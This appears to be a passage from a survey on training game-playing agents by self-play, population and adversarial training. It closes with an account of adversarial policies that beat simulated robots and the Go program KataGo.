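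With latest-copy self-play, each checkpoint usually beat the one just before it but alternated between winning and losing against the rest. A learner trained against the newer half of its history tended to beat that half and lose to versions just outside it. Sampling opponents uniformly from the whole history came closest to steady progress, with each checkpoint beating most earlier ones. Uniform sampling also did better against earlier checkpoints than a growing population with equilibrium weights, whose checkpoints after the 37th lost to the 20th through 26th.

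These comparisons rest on one training run per rule, though Hernandez and colleagues call the behaviour representative of many runs. A learner that beats its past versions may still lose to a strategy that none of them used.

With equal sampling, the learner meets early checkpoints more often than later ones over a whole training run, because the early ones are available for longer. This may explain part of the method's success. Hernandez and colleagues worried that it would waste games on nearly random opponents, but when they tried a rule that favoured newer checkpoints, the cycles came back.

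*Syllabus* (2024) found no difference between latest-copy, equal and prioritised sampling after 65.5 million steps of training in Laser Tag, a grid game in which two agents score by hitting each other with a beam. This is weak evidence against using old checkpoints, because the test opponent moved at random, and Littman's soccer experiments showed that results against random play are a poor measure of exploitability. The learner also added a checkpoint only once every 800 updates in a run of 4,000. *Syllabus* suggests that longer training might be needed to see a benefit.

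### Where the strategies overlap

Self-play against old checkpoints already trains a policy against a population, but all the population's members come from one lineage. Hernandez and colleagues' definition of self-play requires every opponent to derive, at least indirectly, from the policy in training. *Deep RL Agent for a Real-Time Action Strategy Game* (2020) describes a method with several lineages. The method trains a group of policies by drawing two at a time, sometimes the same one twice, and picking a recent version of each. This is recent-window self-play if the group has one policy, and population training in which every member also practises against its own past if it has more.

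Prioritised self-play moves towards adversarial training because it favours opponents that do well against the learner. A common rule gives an opponent that the learner beats with probability $x$ a weight proportional to $(1-x)^2$. Suppose the saved checkpoints are one each of rock, paper and scissors, the learner currently plays paper, and a tie counts as half a win. The rule puts 80% of the weight on scissors, 20% on paper and none on rock. The best response to this mixture is rock, which loses to the paper policy it replaces. Concentrating on hard opponents can therefore bring back the forgetting that old checkpoints are meant to prevent.

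Developers often mix rules. Gavin and Bronz (2026), in *Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained simulated drones to catch another drone that was learning to escape. Each side played half its episodes against the other side's latest policy and half against policies drawn from that side's growing pool, using the weighting just described. A policy joined its side's pool only after it performed well enough against the whole opposing pool. Gavin and Bronz report that prioritised sampling made the policies more robust to different opponent strategies, though they tested this only in simulation.

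Adversarial training becomes population training once the trainer keeps the old exploiters. Suppose the learner again starts by playing rock. Its exploiter, paper, goes into the pool, and the learner switches to scissors. The next exploiter is rock, and against equal parts paper and rock the learner switches to paper. The third exploiter is scissors, so the pool now contains all three actions. The learner can still be exploited, because every policy ties on average with an equal mixture of the three, and so training does not favor the one policy that nobody can exploit. To become unexploitable, the learner has to adopt the pool's equilibrium mixture as its own policy.

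The iterated adversarial training that Tseng and colleagues tried in Go falls between these two forms. Over nine iterations, their victim played 18% of its training games against a frozen copy of the newest exploiter and the rest against itself. Older exploiters did not return as opponents, but the victim's training data still included games from all earlier iterations, which kept past attacks in training without a population of opponents to maintain. With at least 16 visits, the victim typically beat the older exploiters as well.

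In *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training*, Czempin and Gleave (2022) combined adversarial and population training more directly. They trained one protagonist against many opponents that differed only in their random starting weights. They alternated between training the opponents against a fixed protagonist and training the protagonist against all the opponents. Each opponent is in effect an exploiter that keeps learning, and the random starting weights are meant to lead the opponents to different weaknesses in the protagonist.

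### Practical differences

The strategies differ most in which policies search for the learner's weaknesses. Self-play exposes a flaw only if the learner happens to reveal it while trying to beat copies of itself. Adversarial training gives the search to a separate policy, which can devote all its training to beating one frozen target. In a population, the search depends on what the other members are trained to do, and if the opponents are fixed, there is no search.

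An exploiter also doesn't have to play well in general, so a Go program that trained only against exploiters would get little practice at ordinary Go. This is why Tseng and colleagues kept 82% of the victim's games as self-play, where the opponent is always as strong as the learner. Old checkpoints provide less reliable practice. Gavin and Bronz argue that sampling them equally wastes games on opponents too weak or too strong to teach the learner much.

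Self-play usually takes the least compute, since it trains one policy and needs no separate opponent. Adversarial training also has to train a new exploiter in every round. The last exploiter trained by Tseng and colleagues used 26% as much training compute as the victim it attacked, and it trained only on its own moves from each game. Czempin and Gleave's method multiplies training compute by $n+1$ for $n$ opponents, because every opponent trains for as long as the protagonist. With 25 million steps per policy, their largest Laser Tag population of 80 opponents takes about 2 billion steps, compared with 25 million for self-play, although many of the policies can train in parallel.

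Equilibrium weights also require a table of results between all members of the population. Hernandez and colleagues played 30 matches to estimate each win rate in their tables. At that rate, 100 policies would need about 150,000 matches, and each estimate would still have a standard error of up to 9 percentage points.

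## The argument that self-play makes policies robust

A developer who trains by self-play hopes to get robustness without searching for dangerous opponents, because the learner acts as its own opponent. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* sets out the reasoning before rejecting it: self-play is adversarial by nature, and idealised versions of it provably converge to a Nash equilibrium, which no opponent can exploit. The argument needs four premises.

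1. The opponent is always as strong as the learner, so it punishes the mistakes the learner currently makes.
2. Training converges, so the policy eventually stops changing.
3. The policy it settles on is a global equilibrium, which no opponent can beat on average, however differently that opponent plays.
4. The neural network plays equally well in positions that never came up in training.

If all four hold, the policy is close to equilibrium in every state an opponent can steer the game into, and the guarantee for two-player zero-sum games applies.

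### An opponent of equal strength

The first premise has a sound basis in how networks learn. Under Elo ratings, a player with a rating advantage of $x$ wins with probability

$$P = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha x}},$$

where $\alpha$ is a positive constant. A small improvement in rating raises $P$ at the rate $\alpha P(1-P)$. That is $0.25\alpha$ between equal players but only about $0.01\alpha$ for a learner that already wins 99% of its games, so the learning signal is 25 times weaker. Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, use this model to explain why training against a much weaker opponent teaches a learner almost nothing. Self-play keeps $P$ near one half without anyone having to choose the opponents.

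In *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning under Imperfect Information in Big 2*, Patwa (2026) compared three choices of training opponent in a four-player card game. Each player starts with 13 cards, and the first to get rid of them all wins. One learner played only current copies of itself, another also played against saved checkpoints, and a third played only Smart, a hand-written policy designed to shed many cards without breaking up useful combinations. Each run covered 320,000 games. Patwa then tested each learner against three copies of the same script, either Smart or one of two simpler ones, so an average player would win 25% of games.

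| Training opponents | Wins against Random | Wins against Greedy | Wins against Smart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current copies | 90.1% | 64.8% | 43.5% |
| Copies and checkpoints | 88.7% | 61.6% | 40.6% |
| Smart only | 83.9% | 55.4% | 37.8% |

The learner that trained only against Smart did worst against Smart itself. Patwa suggests that a deterministic opponent keeps leading the game into the same few situations, and that training against old checkpoints uses part of the training budget on mistakes the learner has already learned to exploit. Training against current copies of the learner also gave the best results with a second learning algorithm, against all three scripted opponents.

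These results rest on one training run per setting and 1,000 test games per figure. Self-play's 2.9-point lead over checkpoint training against Smart is only about 1.3 standard errors. Self-play also had more training data. With current copies in every seat, the learner trained on all four players' decisions, but against Smart it trained on only one player's, about a quarter as many per game. Some of the advantage may therefore come from the extra examples rather than the matched opponent. More examples per game are a real benefit of self-play, especially on a small budget. But Patwa expects that checkpoints might improve robustness in longer training.

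The Big 2 study measured average performance against scripted opponents and did not train an exploiter. Littman's soccer experiments showed that such results are weak evidence about exploitability.

An equally strong opponent also won't necessarily punish every mistake, because a copy of the learner shares its misjudgements. If both players wrongly believe that a group of stones is safe, neither will attack it, and playing more games won't correct the belief. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* accepts a weaker version of the premise, that self-play tends to find the easy exploits and so makes the policy robust to them. If so, the remaining exploits are those that self-play is bad at finding.

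### Transitive and cyclic parts of a game

Whether training converges depends partly on the game. Balduzzi and colleagues treat each trained agent as a single strategy and write $\phi(v,w)$ for how well agent $v$ does against agent $w$, for example its chance of winning minus one half. In a symmetric zero-sum game, $\phi(v,w) = -\phi(w,v)$. They prove that every such function is the sum of a transitive part and a cyclic part:

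$$\phi(v,w) = \underbrace{f(v) - f(w)}_{\text{transitive}} + \underbrace{c(v,w)}_{\text{cyclic}}.$$

Here $f(v)$ is agent $v$'s average result against the whole population and works like a rating. The remainder $c(v,w)$ is the part of the result that the ratings don't account for. It averages to zero over all opponents $w$, so any advantage it gives $v$ over some agents comes with a disadvantage against others.

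In a purely transitive game, a learner that beats its latest copy must have a higher rating, so it also beats every earlier version. Balduzzi and colleagues point out that self-play is based on the assumption that this always happens. In a purely cyclic game such as rock-paper-scissors, beating the latest copy doesn't show whether the learner beats earlier versions.

One might expect a learner that takes small steps to escape the cycling, but their disc game shows otherwise. Each agent is a point in a disc of radius 1, with coordinates $(v_1, v_2)$, and

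$$\phi(v,w) = v_1w_2 - v_2w_1.$$

The most any opponent can win against $v$ is $|v|$, the distance of $v$ from the centre, so only the agent at the centre is unexploitable. Suppose the learner takes a small step in the direction that most improves its result against its own copy. This direction, $(v_2, -v_1)$, is at right angles to the line from the centre. If the step has length $\eta|v|$, the new agent beats the old one by $\eta|v|^2$, but its distance from the centre grows by a factor of $\sqrt{1+\eta^2}$.

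With $\eta = 0.1$, the learner starts 0.1 from the centre, spirals outwards and reaches the edge after about 460 steps and seven laps. Every version beats the one before it, but exploitability rises from 0.1 to its maximum of 1 over the same period.

Fictitious play avoids this failure, but it reaches equilibrium only in the limit of infinitely many rounds, and real training runs are finite. In *SUB-PLAY*, Ma, Dai and colleagues (2024) attribute successful attacks on trained agents to this gap. They argue that self-play cannot guarantee an equilibrium in finite training, and that opponents can exploit any policy that is not at equilibrium. The second claim is correct, but it doesn't establish how large the loss is. Few developers would worry about a policy with an exploitability of 0.001, even though it is not at equilibrium.

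### Whether cycles fade at high skill

In *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) argue that the games people enjoy are structured less like the disc game and more like a spinning top. Height represents general strength, and width represents the amount of non-transitivity among strategies of that strength. The top is widest in the middle, where players of similar skill have many styles that beat one another in cycles. It narrows towards the bottom, where strategies lose to almost all others, and towards the upper end, where skill matters more than style. If this picture is right, self-play should become increasingly reliable as a learner improves beyond the middle.

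The hypothesis allows for long cycles, and Czarnecki and colleagues prove that they exist with a construction in which players use their early moves as a code. Suppose each player can send $n$ bits through its moves while both a win and a loss are still possible. Each of $2^n$ strategies can then encode an identity number in its moves, decode the opponent's number, look up in a shared table which of the two should win, and play to produce that result. The table can hold any pattern of wins and losses, including a single cycle through all $2^n$ strategies. In Go, $n$ is at least 1,000, so the game contains a cycle of at least $2^{1000}$ strategies. Nobody trying to win would play like this, and the hypothesis places such strategies in the wide middle.

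To look for the shape, the researchers sampled about 1,000 agents for each of several games, mostly by running search programs with different depths and random seeds. They found a Nash equilibrium among the agents, set aside the agents it used as the first cluster, and repeated the process with the rest. A large cluster indicates many styles of comparable strength. In games such as Connect Four and 3-by-3 Go, the clusters were largest among agents of middling strength and smaller among weaker and stronger ones. *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (2021) found the same shape in records of human play from two online chess servers, and *JiangJun* (2023) found it in more than 10,000 games of Xiangqi, or Chinese chess.

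The paper's learning experiments are less favourable to self-play. Czarnecki and colleagues started with a population of the weakest agents and repeatedly replaced the oldest member with the weakest agent that beat the population on average. Small populations cycled in every real game. Above a critical size, which varied between games, training reached the strongest agents in almost all experiments. The researchers chose this rule to make progress as slow as possible, so a practical learner might do better. Still, the results support self-play mainly for learners that are already strong when they start, for instance from imitating human experts or using search.

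The attack on KataGo is hard to reconcile with the claim that cycles fade at high levels of skill. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* cites the spinning-top paper and notes that games involving a program as strong as KataGo should be mostly transitive. Yet KataGo beats professionals, the exploiter beats KataGo, and most amateurs beat the exploiter.

One explanation is that search programs and human players try to win against opponents in general, so a sample of them contains few strategies that work against only one victim. In an invented population of 90% amateurs, 9% champions and 1% exploiters, champions always beat amateurs, amateurs always beat exploiters, and exploiters always beat champions. If a win scores 1 and a loss scores −1, the average results are 0.89 for a champion, −0.08 for an amateur and −0.81 for an exploiter. A rating list would put the exploiters last, although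 they beat the champions every time. With equal numbers of the three, all the ratings would be 0 and the game would be entirely cyclic. Balduzzi and colleagues had already warned that an agent that seems to be dominated may belong to a cycle whose other members are missing from the sample.

A defender of the hypothesis can reply that KataGo is lower on the spinning top than its record suggests. The hypothesis has to hold at the highest point, since an equilibrium policy loses to nobody, but beating professionals does not prove that a program is close to equilibrium. This reply may save the hypothesis, but it doesn't help the argument for self-play. Developers usually judge a program's height by its results against ordinary opponents, and they cannot determine from those results whether it has reached the part where cycles are rare.

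Czarnecki and colleagues acknowledge that reinforcement learning can satisfy its training objective with highly exploitable strategies. As one example, they note that human players found exploits in OpenAI Five, OpenAI's self-play program for the team video game Dota 2. They suggest that non-transitivity may affect learning algorithms more than it affects people.

### Local equilibria

Even if training converges, it may reach only a local equilibrium, where neither player gains by changing its policy slightly. This can happen because gradient-based learning adjusts a policy by small amounts. A Nash equilibrium also rules out gains from large changes.

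In rock-paper-scissors the two conditions are equivalent. The average payoff is linear in a player's probabilities, so if switching entirely to paper would gain 0.25 a round, moving 1% of the way gains 0.0025. A learner can follow that signal. In longer games, a plan may increase the payoff only if the player completes it.

Suppose a trick consists of three unusual moves in a row, and the learner makes each with probability $p$ when it gets the chance. Completing the trick earns 1 more than normal play, but starting it and then giving up costs 0.1. The expected gain is

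$$p^3 - 0.1\,(p - p^3) = 1.1p^3 - 0.1p,$$

which is negative until $p$ exceeds about 0.3. A learner that never tries the trick loses by trying it occasionally, so training pushes $p$ back towards 0. An opponent that always plays all three moves gains 1 a game. Two copies can stay at $p=0$ indefinitely without learning either the trick or the defence against it, and this can happen in a game with no cycles at all.

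A separate exploiter may avoid the trap because it starts from a different policy. If each decision offers two options, a learner that starts at random has $p = 0.5$ and already gains from the trick. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* trained its attackers from random weights, partly because they had no access to KataGo's weights and partly to encourage them to explore for weaknesses. But Ma and colleagues warn that an exploiter that sees only part of the game may also get stuck in a poor local optimum.

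### Positions that self-play never reaches

The last premise concerns generalisation. Go has far too many positions for training to cover more than a tiny fraction, so the network has to judge the rest by their resemblance to positions it has seen. In self-play, it sees only positions that arise when both players choose moves as the learner does.

The probability of following a given line of play is the product of the probabilities of all its moves. If a line includes five moves that the learner makes only 1% of the time, self-play follows it at most once in ten billion games. An opponent can reach the end of that line by making those five moves every time, as long as the learner gives its usual replies. The learner then has no experience of a position that may be routine for its opponent.

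Two copies can therefore appear to have converged when neither can find an improvement in the games they play. In situations those games don't reach, the network's moves are untested extrapolations. The problem may grow as training proceeds, because a confident policy varies its play less. Patwa found that the Big 2 learner often assigned one play more than 90% probability, even when the best play was unclear.

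Adding a moderate reward for randomness raised that learner's win rate against Smart from 37.1% to 43.5%, but doubling the reward lowered it to 39.7%. Patwa attributes the gain to better exploration and less predictable play. This fits the idea that wider coverage helps, although these figures also come from single runs.

### Self-play in simulated driving

The largest experiment supporting self-play combined it with deliberate variation. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) at Apple trained a driving policy in a simulator called Gigaflow. One neural network controlled every moving road user, up to 150 in each simulated world, and learned from 1.6 billion kilometres of driving without human data.

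The researchers gave each copy different weights for goals such as avoiding collisions, staying in lane and stopping at red lights, so that the copies would not all drive alike. Some drove cautiously, others tended to run red lights, and a few would drive against traffic. No copy could observe another's weights, so the policy had to handle drivers with unknown intentions. Varying the weights addresses the coverage problem more directly than plain self-play does.

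The policy then beat the best specialist systems on three driving benchmarks without training on any of them. The benchmarks introduced unfamiliar maps, sensor errors and other drivers that followed hand-written rules. On one benchmark, the policy had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenarios, and Cusumano-Towner and colleagues judged that only five were both avoidable and the policy's fault. *TerraZero* (2026) calls this robustness to distributional shift, meaning conditions that differ from those in training. The benchmarks did not test worst-case robustness, because their drivers were not trained to make the policy fail. A worst-case test would also be hard to interpret, because driving is not a zero-sum game.

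In the study's simulations, copies of the policy drove among one another for an average of 17.5 years, or more than 3 million kilometres, between incidents. The researchers set every copy to prioritise safety, reduced the random disturbances used in training and let the policy act more often. They mention for reference that American drivers average about 829,000 kilometres per police-reported crash, but those drivers share real roads with people who drive differently from them. The simulation result therefore measures how reliably cautious copies of the policy cooperate.

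A smaller project found that cooperation between copies of a policy can differ from cooperation with strangers. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) trained similar policies on a map of Tartu, Estonia. They tested 63 scenarios in which two copies approached an intersection on a collision course, and the copies never crashed. But in 59% of cases, the car on the main road gave way to the car on the side road, contrary to traffic rules. Hiding the stop lines from the policy changed who gave way in only one scenario.

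The copies had thus learned to avoid each other without relying on the road markings, using a method that a human driver would not know. In a benchmark with other kinds of drivers, the policy sometimes pulled out to overtake, met an oncoming car and stopped. The other car stopped too, and neither cleared the road. Sisask and colleagues say their policies likely fell short of Gigaflow in part because they relied too much on other vehicles to cooperate. On one set of routes, their policies scored about 30 out of 100, while Gigaflow scored 93.

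Much of that gap may have nothing to do with self-play. Their networks were about a tenth the size of Gigaflow's and trained on at most 630 years of simulated driving, compared with 9,500. The reward was also badly specified, because it penalised running a red light only when a car crossed a line across the entering lane. Some cars went round the line through the oncoming lane. Self-play did not correct this, because copies that share a flawed reward have no incentive to punish one another for exploiting it.

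*SPACeR* (2025) raises the wider concern that self-play drivers may behave unpredictably and fail to coordinate safely with people. It is also unclear how much Gigaflow's success depended on self-play. *DriveZero* (2026) compared a policy that controlled one car in mixed traffic with a policy that also controlled up to ten of the surrounding vehicles. The self-play version was not consistently better, even though it trained for twice as many updates. The comparison put few copies of the policy on the road, so self-play might still help more in traffic as dense as Gigaflow's.

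## Adversarial policies: opponents that win without playing well

Two studies ran the worst-case test that the driving benchmarks lacked, using zero-sum games and agents trained by self-play. In 2019, Gleave and colleagues trained opponents against simulated robots. In 2022, *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* reported the first of two attacks on KataGo. The trained opponents won most of their games, although they could barely play by ordinary standards.

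### What the attacker can do

Earlier attacks on reinforcement learning agents tampered with their observations, for example by adding faint noise to the images an agent receives. Real attackers can seldom do this. As Gleave and colleagues point out, a pedestrian's actions can change what a self-driving car's camera records, but the pedestrian can't edit pixels or make a building disappear. They therefore let the attacker control only the other player, so any misleading observation had to come from that player's actions.

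The same restriction matters in Go. Around the time of the KataGo attacks, Lan and colleagues showed that adding two chosen moves to a board could make KataGo play badly when it searched with fewer than 50 visits. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* argues that these positions are unrealistic, because the move history implies that KataGo has just chosen a poor move. An attacker who could dictate KataGo's moves would have easier ways to win, such as making it resign.

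Attackers differ in how much they can find out about the victim. The robot attackers could only watch the victim's actions. The KataGo attackers could also run the victim's network on any position and read its output, but they could not see its weights. This level of access is realistic for anyone who has a copy of the program. An attacker who trains against one program and then plays another needs no access to the second one.

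### Robots that fall over

Bansal and colleagues had built the robot games and trained the victims in 2018. They trained the robots in pairs, each against randomly chosen old versions of its opponent, for between 680 million and 1,360 million timesteps. Each robot observes the position, velocity and contact forces of its own joints, and the position of its opponent's joints. Gleave and colleagues used four of the games:

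- In You Shall Not Pass, a humanoid runner tries to reach a finish line and a humanoid blocker tries to stop it.
- Kick and Defend is a penalty shoot-out between a kicker and a goalkeeper.
- In Sumo Humans, a player wins by staying on its feet after its opponent has fallen.
- Sumo Ants is the same contest between four-legged robots.

Each attacker trained for 20 million timesteps, less than 3% of the number used to train the victim. Training an attacker took about eight hours on four processor cores. The attacker received a positive reward for a win and a negative one for a loss or a tie, with no guidance on how to play.

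The attacker in You Shall Not Pass never stands up. It drops to the ground in a contorted position, and the runner falls over without being touched. This attacker won 86% of its games, whereas the blocker that Bansal and colleagues had trained by self-play won 47%. The goalkeeper trained for Kick and Defend never stands up either. In Sumo Humans, an attacker that falls loses at once, so it learned to kneel in a stable position in the middle of the ring. One victim fell over trying to tackle it in 88% of games. Against two other victims, the attacker won only 62% and 45% of games, less than ordinary opponents did.

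The attacker's success in You Shall Not Pass and sumo can't be due only to unfamiliar behavior, such as lying on the ground in front of a runner that has only met standing blockers. Gleave and colleagues tested one opponent that moved at random and another that did not move, and both won less than 1% of games in those two environments. The same opponents won 30% to 50% of games in Kick and Defend, but a goalkeeper there wins whenever the kicker fails to score, so some of those wins may have come from ordinary misses.

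In the most informative test, the researchers blinded the runner to its opponent by replacing its observation of the blocker's position with a fixed, typical starting position. They changed nothing else. The blind runner won 99% of its games against the attacker that had beaten the sighted runner 86% of the time. Blindness hurt the runner against the ordinary blocker, whose win rate rose from 47% to 78%. An ideal decision-maker never does worse with more information, because it can ignore what it doesn't need. The attacker's body was just as much in the way of the blind runner, so the attacker must have been winning through what the sighted runner observed.

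Gleave and colleagues also recorded the activity inside the victims' networks. They fitted a statistical model to the activity recorded against an ordinary opponent, then measured how probable the activity against other opponents was under that model. The trained attackers produced the least probable activity, which fits the explanation that a network's responses become unreliable far from the situations in its training. But random movement produced activity that was only slightly more probable, and it hardly ever won in You Shall Not Pass or sumo, so in those games the attacker must also have been steering the victim towards particular mistakes.

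The researchers expected an attack to work better when the attacker controls more of the numbers in the victim's observations. Results from Sumo gave some support for this. An opponent's joint positions take up 24 numbers for a humanoid and 15 for a four-legged ant, and the attack was much less successful against ants. The evidence is thin because it covers only two body types, and the ant is presumably also harder to make fall over because it has four legs.

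#### Fine-tuning against the attacker

An obvious defence is to continue training the victim against the opponent that beat it. When Gleave and colleagues tried this in You Shall Not Pass, the attacker's win rate fell from 87% to about 10%. However, a runner trained only against the attacker lost its skill against the ordinary blocker. A second runner, which faced one or the other at random during training, kept more of that skill, but the ordinary blocker still won 57% of games against it, up from 48% before the extra training.

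The researchers then froze the two fine-tuned runners and trained new attackers against them. These won at least as often as the first attacker had, and they also beat the original runner. But they won differently, by lying on the ground where the runner would trip over them. Fine-tuning seems to have removed the runner's tendency to fall without contact and forced the new attackers to use their bodies as obstacles. One round of fine-tuning did not make the runner hard to beat, but Gleave and colleagues take the change in tactics as a reason to try the defence on a larger scale.

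### The rules of Go that matter here

The robots were far from expert at their games, so we might expect their policies to have serious weaknesses. KataGo is a harder test for adversarial policies because it plays Go much better than any human.

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the points of a grid, usually 19 by 19. Connected stones of one colour form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player captures an opposing group by filling its last liberty, and the whole group comes off the board. A player may pass instead of placing a stone, and two passes in a row end the game.

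Human players then agree on which stones are dead, meaning they could not have escaped capture, and remove them before counting. Computer programs usually play under the Tromp-Taylor rules, which need no agreement. Each player scores a point for every stone they have on the board and for every empty point in an area that touches only their stones. A single enemy stone left inside an area can therefore cancel the points for the empty space around it, even if a human player would call that stone dead. The KataGo experiments used a slightly milder version, which removes enemy stones only from areas enclosed by pass-alive groups, which the opponent could not capture even if their owner passed on every remaining turn.

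### Training against a frozen KataGo

The two KataGo attackers described in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* learned with a modified form of KataGo's training method. KataGo learns from both sides of its self-play games, but the attackers played against a frozen KataGo and learned only from their own moves, because learning from KataGo's moves would have taught them to imitate it. Their networks were also small, needing about a fiftieth of the computation that KataGo's network needs to evaluate a position.

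The attackers chose each move with a tree search of 600 visits. As in approximate best response, the search took KataGo's replies from KataGo's own network. This prediction is exact if KataGo plays without search, but it underestimates KataGo's skill if KataGo searches. Running KataGo's full search at each of its turns in the tree corrects the error, but multiplies the computation by the number of visits KataGo uses. The team used the faster version for training and the slower one only for tests.

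A network with random starting weights would lose every game against KataGo at full strength, so the team first trained each attacker against early, weaker versions. Whenever the attacker won more than half its games, it moved on to a stronger version. For the second attacker, the last stages also gradually increased KataGo's search budget to 131,072 visits. The attackers could learn even from games they lost, because KataGo's training method also teaches a network to predict details such as which player will own each point at the end of the game.

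### The passing trick

The first attacker secures one corner and leaves scattered stones across the rest of the board, where KataGo dominates. A human player would consider those stones dead and KataGo far ahead. KataGo's network often evaluates the position the same way, and KataGo passes. The attacker then passes too, ending the game, and the scattered stones keep most of KataGo's territory from counting.

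Without search, KataGo plays at about the level of a weak professional. It lost 99.9% of its games to this attacker, whose training used 0.13% as much compute as KataGo's. In a sample of 250 games, KataGo lost all 247 in which it passed and won the other three. After its last move, it estimated its chance of winning at above 99.5% and its average lead at about 134 points, although it was one move away from losing by about 86.

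Some readers of the study objected that KataGo had really won these games and was only following human etiquette. The team replied that it had switched off KataGo's settings for human-style play, and that KataGo's network receives the scoring rules as an input. These rules were at least as common in its training as any other set, but KataGo's creator, David Wu, estimated their share at between a few per cent and 20%, so most of the training used other rules. The games show that KataGo can fail badly under rules it was built to handle, but they are weaker evidence of its skill at the parts of Go that players care about.

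The team then blocked the trick with a hand-written rule that stopped KataGo from passing while it had a legal move outside its own permanently secure territory. The attacker lost all 1,000 games against this defended version. In ordinary play, the defended version was nearly as strong as the original, winning 461 of 1,000 games against it when both used 2,048 visits. A small amount of search also stopped the attack, as the attacker could not beat the undefended KataGo at 32 visits or more.

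The rule created a new weakness. In a standoff that Go players call seki, whoever moves first loses stones, so both players should pass, but the rule forced the defended KataGo to move. Another attacker, which started from the weights of an early KataGo network, learned to set up these standoffs. It consistently beat the defended version but lost to the undefended one.

### The cyclic attack

The second attacker, trained from random weights against the defended version, found a four-step strategy unrelated to passing.

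1. The attacker places a small group in an area where it appears to have no chance of surviving.
2. KataGo surrounds the group, and its surrounding stones join up into a closed ring.
3. The attacker gradually surrounds the ring from outside, while KataGo plays elsewhere.
4. The attacker fills the ring's last liberties and captures it, which gains enough points to decide the game.

In a typical game analysed by Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning passed 90% before move 10. The attacker started the inner group on move 20 and began to surround KataGo's stones on move 74. Until move 189, KataGo could have saved the ring with a move that even someone who had played for a few months might find. In most of the games KataGo lost, its estimate stayed above 99% until shortly before the capture, often until one move before.

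The table gives the attacker's results against the strongest KataGo network of the time.

| Version of KataGo | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the passing rule | No search | 100% | 1,048 |
| Original | No search | 100% | 1,000 |
| With the passing rule | 4,096 | 95.7% | 1,052 |
| Original | 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| Original | 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| Original | 10 million | 72% | 50 |

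The similar results for the two versions indicate that the attacker was not exploiting a side effect of the passing rule. At 4,096 visits, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players. Ten million visits take more than an hour per move on a powerful home computer. The 72% win rate comes from only 50 games, so the true rate could be from about 58% to 84%, but even 58% would be remarkable for such a weak player.

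More search helps to some extent. Pelrine chose ten positions in which KataGo, at 1,600 visits, had made a losing move when a winning one was available. With 500,000 visits, it found a winning move in eight of them. Those games came from an earlier version of the attacker. The finished attacker had trained against much more search, and KataGo had to look further ahead to see its traps. In the games this attacker won against 10 million visits, KataGo's last chance to avoid losing came an average of 8.4 moves before the capture, compared with 6.4 in the earlier games. In five positions from games KataGo had lost at 1 million visits, it still chose a losing move with 1 billion.

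David Wu suggested that Go networks struggle to judge a group that loops round and connects to itself, a shape that seldom occurs in ordinary games. The team tested this by changing the colour of one stone so that the ring was no longer closed. This barely affected the true state of the game, but it greatly altered the evaluations of many KataGo networks and produced a clear difference in a few parts of the network's 26th layer. The result is good evidence that the closed shape causes the misjudgement. It also fits the argument that self-play leaves a network untested in positions that rarely arise when it plays a copy of itself, although nobody has shown exactly what the network computes incorrectly.

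### Amateurs and experts

A Go novice on the research team beat both attackers, the passing one overwhelmingly and the cyclic one by a smaller margin. The team also let the public play the cyclic attacker for a month on KGS, an online Go server. Over more than 2,300 games, it earned a rank of about 17 kyu, a novice's level. The attacker planned its moves as if each human opponent were KataGo, but the team doubts that a better model of its opponents would have helped much, because the attackers also did poorly against some other versions of KataGo. For example, the passing attacker eventually won about 22% of games against a KataGo network from a quarter of the way through training, even though that network was weaker than the one it beat almost every time.

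Pelrine, the expert who learned to carry out the cyclic attack unaided, won 14 of 15 games on KGS against the strongest bot available there, which the team had no part in building. He then gave the bot 3, 5 and 9 extra stones at the start and won each time. A human professional with a nine-stone advantage would almost never lose to anyone. Pelrine also beat KataGo and another strong program, Leela Zero, when each used 100,000 visits. Fifteen games is a small sample, and a 93% score is compatible with a true win rate as low as 68%, but top professionals normally can't beat these programs at all.

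The trained attacker did much worse against programs it had not trained on. It won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo, both at superhuman settings. This is probably because its search still predicted KataGo's replies and so planned for moves that the other programs did not make, while a person can adjust the plan during the game. Other human players have since used the attack to beat ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, FineArt and Sai. Several programs built by different groups therefore share the weakness, although the moves that exploit it vary.

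*Adversarial policies in Go*, the project's website, describes the strategy as simple enough for an amateur to copy. The recorded results come from an expert, who still had to hold enough of the remaining board for the capture to decide the game. The strategy seems to have been difficult to discover. KataGo had been public since 2019, and professionals and enthusiasts used it regularly, but the researchers know of nobody who exploited the weakness before they did. KataGo's developers later trained it on cyclic positions, but new attackers overcame that defence.

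### Can't any fixed policy be exploited?

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* accepts that KataGo had to have weaknesses. No program plays Go perfectly, and a frozen program keeps making the same mistakes, so an opponent that trains against it for long enough should find some of them. Still, one could reasonably have expected KataGo's weaknesses to be hard to find and to give an opponent little advantage.

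The adversary won 97.3% of its games against KataGo at 4,096 visits. By the calculation that gave AlphaZero an exploitability of at least 0.3, KataGo's is at least 0.95 out of a possible 1. An imperfect program could have a much lower exploitability, losing only slightly more than half its games even to the opponent best able to exploit it.

Gleave and colleagues answer the objection by noting that their victims had trained by self-play specifically to become robust to opponents. Theorists already knew that self-play might stop at a local equilibrium. The experiments showed that this happens in practice, in agents that beat a range of ordinary opponents.

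The attacker can't have beaten KataGo through longer training or more search, since it used 14% as much training compute and searched 600 positions a move. Anyone could win that way with a similar program, and it would reveal no particular flaw in KataGo. The attacker's losses to amateurs also rule out the possibility that it won through a more efficient way of training a strong player.

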